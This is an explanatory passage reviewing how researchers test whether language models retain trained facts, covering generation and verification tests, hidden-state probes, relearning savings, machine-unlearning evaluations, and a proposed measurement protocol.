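A generation test and a verification test of the same fact have four possible combinations of results. Each combination has more than one possible cause, so none of them establishes whether the weights still store the fact.

| Outcome | What it supports | What else could produce it | Tests that help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates and verifies | The fact is stored, and both questions bring it out | A lucky pick among trained names; a memorized response to one wording | Reworded and reversed questions; questions that combine the fact with another |
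| Generates, fails to verify | The fact is stored, and the open question brings it out | Verification may fail through a bias towards "no", trouble with the wording, or a candidate that is a poor cue | The same kind of yes/no question about well-known facts; a choice between the answer and a swapped foil |
| Fails to generate, verifies | Some information about the fact survives | Guessing; a yes-bias; familiar names | Swapped foils; hints that leave out the answer; the rank of the answer |
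| Fails both | The fact may be gone | A changed answer format; refusals; a bias towards "no"; newer answers that outscore the right one | Control questions; example questions; relearning |

When the name is invented, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. A model that writes "Hoibalbali" for the right disease, and not for other diseases, must have the link between the name and the disease somewhere in its weights. If the model fails, another prompt might still have worked, because the test tried only a few of the many possible prompts.

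### Facts that a model can state but not use

Even a model that passes both tests may be unable to reason with the fact. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* trained six Qwen and Llama models on questions and answers about facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Two of these facts were that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. After training, the models answered more than 97% of the trained questions correctly. On questions that required combining two facts, such as which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo, they scored only 8% to 18% in biomedicine and 5% to 8% on the academic facts.

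The researchers then copied the hidden state for the name in the question from one layer of the network to another while the model processed the same question. Accuracy on the chained biomedical questions rose to between 32% and 54%, which is an upper limit because the researchers picked the layers that worked best. The copy adds no new information, so where it helped, the model already had what it needed, but in a layer where the later steps could not use it. Random disturbances of the hidden states helped much less.

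A wrong answer to a question that chains two facts together is poor evidence that a model has lost either fact. Davidson and colleagues used only single-step facts to separate recall from reasoning. A developer who needs the model to reason with a fact has to test that separately.

### Asking again without giving the answer

When a model fails the generation test, the easiest follow-up tests change the prompt but still leave out the answer. A researcher can give the model the opening of a training sentence, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is", which most closely matches how it learned the fact. Adding a few example questions about other facts can also help. This recovered most of the trivia answers that a Llama model had seemed to lose in medical training.

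Taking many samples can reveal an answer that is no longer the model's first choice. Eight samples are usually enough to catch an answer the model gives 30% of the time, and 1,000 are usually enough to catch one it gives 0.3% of the time. The researcher also has to count how often the same answer appears in response to other questions, because a model picking at random among the 25 medical answers would write "Hoibalbali" about 40 times in 1,000 samples.

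If the weights are open, the researcher can compute the probability of a rare answer directly instead of waiting for it to appear in samples. Suppose the log-probability of "Hoibalbali" is −12 after the question about its own disease and averages −18 after questions about other invented diseases. The model would write the name about six times in a million, so even 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss it. Yet the name is about 400 times as probable after the right question as after the others, which is good evidence that the link survives. O'Neill and colleagues found that 69% of log-probability remained after later training, but that figure lacks a comparison of this kind.

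Ranking the answer against the other trained answers can also show whether the model has kept the fact. If "Hoibalbali" comes first among the 25 medical names but penicillin outscores them all, the model has kept the link and something else is stopping it from giving that name. Long names have lower probabilities than short ones, so the ranking should use each name's score relative to its own average over other questions.

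### Encoded facts that models do not recall

Calderon and colleagues estimated how many factual errors come from missing knowledge by testing whether models could complete each fact in its original context. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of its 2,150 facts. Two test whether the model has encoded the fact, four are open questions about it, and four are multiple-choice versions of those.

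The encoding questions, one a completion and one a direct question, both follow the source passage up to the answer, typically about 100 words. Write g(q) for the share of correct responses to question q. The definitions are

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions,

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four open questions.

Two of the open questions follow the order of the passage and two reverse it.

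The strongest of the 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at one billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. Much of that gain did not turn into recall, as up to 40% of the facts were encoded but could not be recalled without reasoning.

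Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model has encoded a fact if it passes either of two questions but knows it only if it passes all four of the others. If a model had a 0.9 probability of passing each of the six questions, independently of the others, it would have encoded 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though the questions are equally hard. This calculation probably overstates the effect, because real results are not independent: a model that never learned a fact will tend to fail all six questions. Comparing the pass rate on one completion question with the pass rate on one open question would avoid the problem.

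The same caution applies to rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to recall. But pass rates per question of 0.96 for popular facts and 0.89 for rare ones would produce similar figures, with the model knowing about 85% and 63% of the facts and having encoded nearly all of both.

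The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the encoding test detects stored knowledge. By reasoning, models built for it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. This difference could also arise because encoded facts are easier to infer from other knowledge, but inference should help little on questions that need only one step. The multiple-choice results fit this account too, since models asked reversed questions could recognize answers they had trouble generating.

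A 100-word passage may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage, but they could not test a version of GPT-5 that had never seen the fact. This test is easy for a fine-tuned fact because the model from before fine-tuning is still available. If the earlier model cannot complete the sentence and the fine-tuned model can, the completion must come from fine-tuning.

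### Answers that a model never writes

Completion tests still depend on what the model writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge in the hidden states that does not reach the output. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question, they collected 1,000 sampled answers and added the right answer if the model had not produced it. They then scored every candidate and calculated

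K = the share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one scores higher.

K resembles the AUC, but it compares answers to a single question. Random scoring would give 50%.

One score was the probability that the model would generate the answer, and another was the probability that it would say "True" when the researchers asked it whether the answer was correct. The third came from a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The researchers trained the probe to separate right from wrong answers on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so the probe could not learn the tested facts during training.

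In all 12 combinations of model and type of fact, the probability of "True" ranked answers better than the probability of generating them. This is a gap between verification and generation on the same candidates, where the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes. The probe did better still. It beat the best of the other scores by 40% on average, and its advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

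One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to verify answers, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98 for both the correct "Volvo Buses" and the wrong "BMW Group". The probe ranked both correct names, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all the wrong ones.

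In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that the model knows perfectly but cannot generate. Some of these rankings could be luck. In the Volvo example, 1,000 samples produced only four different wrong answers, and a random ranking would place "Volvo Buses" above all four one time in five. The probe's better ranking in all 12 combinations is stronger evidence, because luck would not produce such a consistent advantage.

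Like a yes/no question, a probe of this kind tests a candidate answer that the researcher supplies, so its success does not show that the model could produce the answer. The probe may also detect the model's uncertainty. A model can reject BMW as the maker of a certain bus with high confidence without having stored who does make it. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues ranked many answers to the same question instead of judging single statements.

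Probes can still perform a task after training meant to make the model forget it. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, then trained it on random labels. Even where its answers fell to chance, probes on its hidden states could still do the task. The study tested skills rather than facts, so it does not show that facts survive in the same way.

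A failed probe is weak evidence that a model has lost a fact, because the probe reads only the hidden states from one prompt, and the weights may hold information that this prompt does not bring out. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point to models on which probes failed but other prompts still drew out the information. Later training can also change the hidden states, so researchers tracking a fact over time should train a new probe at each stage.

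### Relearning as evidence

People can also retain a trace of something that tests of recall and recognition don't detect. In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used another measure, savings, which is how much more easily a person relearns old material than learns new material. T. O. Nelson showed in 1978 that people have savings even for items they can neither recall nor recognize.

Groninger and Groninger (1980) replicated this result in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* with 35 students, who learned 20 number-noun pairs, such as 17 and "queen". Two to four weeks later, the students tried to recall each noun from its number and then to match the full lists of numbers and nouns. The researchers took the pairs that each student failed on both tests, kept about half unchanged, and shuffled the rest so that each number went with a different forgotten noun.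 After studying the new list once, the students recalled 38.3% of the unchanged pairs and 25.3% of the shuffled ones.

Shuffling makes the words in both groups equally familiar, so only a surviving link between a number and its noun could give the old pairs an advantage. With unlimited time to answer, the advantage was smaller, at 38.3% against 31.3%. Nelson had taught the pairs by testing recall, which may have put recognition at a disadvantage. Groninger and Groninger taught them by testing recognition and still found savings.

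Such traces may last for decades. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021), Richard Atkinson, one of the paper's authors, relearned lists of adjectives from his 1954 dissertation. He averaged 2.9 correct words when they were in the original order and 1.6 when they were scrambled, and he did not realize that all of them came from the dissertation. The researchers call the result anecdotal because it concerns one person.

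The same design works for language models. A researcher takes the facts that failed both tests and makes two copies of the model. One copy trains briefly on the original pairings of diseases and cures, and the other on the same diseases with their cures swapped. If the first copy learns its pairings faster, some of the original link has survived. Competition from the old pairings might also slow learning of the swapped ones, but that too requires a surviving link. Each fact can go through both treatments from exactly the same starting point, which is impossible with a person.

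Deeb and Roger criticize relearning speed as a measure because it usually has no baseline, so nobody can tell whether relearning a fact in 20 steps is fast. The swapped pairings supply that baseline. Another of their objections still holds. Some training methods are designed to make a model hard to fine-tune, and these could hide savings by slowing relearning in both copies.

### Claims of deliberate removal

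Developers sometimes use machine unlearning to make a model lose a fact, for example because the fact is private or dangerous. A generation test cannot show that unlearning worked, because a model that has stopped writing the fact may still verify it, as happens after ordinary later training.

Deeb and Roger give a strict definition of removal. If the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In the notation of information theory,

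I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a real fact this is hard to check, because nobody can rerun history with the World Health Organization founded in 1949 instead of 1948. For an invented fact, a researcher can train two models that differ only in which cure goes with which disease, apply the same unlearning to both, and look for any test that still tells them apart.

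For real facts, they used an indirect test in which they divided the unlearned facts into five groups, retrained the model on four, and tested it on the fifth with four-option questions. Because the facts were independent, relearning some should not teach the others, so if accuracy on the fifth group rises, the model must have kept those facts and only stopped expressing them. Zheng and colleagues used the same logic when they retrained a model on half of its old biography questions.

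The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods. One raises the loss on the unwanted facts while protecting other text, one trains the model on wrong answers, and one, called RMU, disturbs the hidden states that the unwanted material produces. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

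The result was different for invented birth years that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the methods but still high for RMU. Guessing among four options would give a rate of about 25% if the original model answered nearly everything correctly, so very little was recovered for those two methods. An earlier version of the study had reported that these facts were also recoverable, but its dataset listed a few names with two different birth years. The result changed when the researchers removed the duplicates.

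Deeb and Roger's retraining test can recover fine-tuned facts that remain in the model. In a separate experiment, they trained birth years into the lower half of the network and then unlearned them by changing only the upper half, so the information must have remained. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%. The low recovery in the main experiment therefore suggests real loss. However, that result rests on one dataset, and the test could miss facts that are hidden separately in different parts of the model.

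Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial, easily reversed changes to a model. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar difference between fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge in two models that process both images and text. During unlearning, fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first epoch, while pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

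In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model on the same facts. Their benchmark, DUAL, contains 28,600 questions that Llama-3.1-8B could already answer. They applied unlearning to some of the facts about cities, both in the original model and in a copy they had first fine-tuned on all the questions. The table shows how closely the responses matched the correct answers, from 0 to 1, for the method that only raises the loss on the unwanted facts.

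| Facts to unlearn | Original model: before | Original model: after | Fine-tuned copy: before | Fine-tuned copy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Popular | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.21 |

Unlearning stopped the answers much more easily in the fine-tuned copy than in the original model. In the original model, unlearning popular facts even raised the score, perhaps because the training made the model more familiar with the question format.

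These results do not show that the copy lost the facts, because Borisiuk and colleagues measured only generation. The copy had known the facts since pretraining, so fine-tuning mainly gave it practice at stating them. Unlearning pushed its scores below those of the original model before unlearning, so it did more than undo the practice, but it may still only have blocked the answers. Deeb and Roger's birth years, by contrast, were new to their model. Retraining the fine-tuned copy on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others would show which of the two studies it resembles.

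An invented cure may therefore be easier to erase than a fact from the web, and failure on both tests is more likely to mean that the model has lost it. But unlearning trains the model directly against a fact, unlike ordinary later training, so the birth-year results do not show how often later training erases facts.

Showing that a model has forgotten a fact also requires testing more than the questions used in training. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) argues that forgetting has to hold for paraphrases, indirect questions and conclusions drawn from related facts that the model still knows. It also checks whether unlearning damages related knowledge. For example, a model that has unlearned the Challenger disaster should still know other facts about the space shuttle Challenger.

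### A protocol for measuring retention

The following procedure would let a researcher follow a set of invented facts through later training.

1. Write at least 150 facts with relations that allow one answer, such as a place of birth, and assign the answers at random. Put the subject first in half of the training sentences for each fact and the answer first in the rest. Keep a further set of similar facts out of training for comparison.
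2. Test the model before and after fine-tuning. Follow only the facts that pass both tests after fine-tuning, and report how many did not.
3. For generation, record one greedy answer and eight samples at temperature 1, with reasoning off. Also record the log-probability of the right answer after its own question and after the questions about other facts.
4. For verification, ask about each true answer and about a foil taken from another trained fact of the same kind, in both the "correct" and "incorrect" forms. Start a new conversation each time, and record the probabilities of "True" and "False" as well as the written verdict. Include well-known facts to check that the model can still answer such questions.
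5. During later training, run both tests after 10 weight updates and then each time the number of updates doubles. Eleven rounds cover about 10,000 updates and include the early stage at which recall can briefly collapse.
6. At the lowest point of generation and at the end, take the facts that fail and try the opening of a training sentence, four example questions and a larger number of samples. Use separate copies of the model to compare relearning of the original and swapped pairings.

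The report should give the number of facts in each of the four outcomes at every stage, and how many moved from one outcome to another. It should state hit and false-alarm rates separately, along with d′, and sort wrong answers into answers from later training, answers from other old facts, refusals, and formatting errors. With 150 facts, a generation score of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between two stages may be due to chance. For facts that fail every test, the report should list the tests and call the facts "not recovered", because the tests can't show that they were erased.
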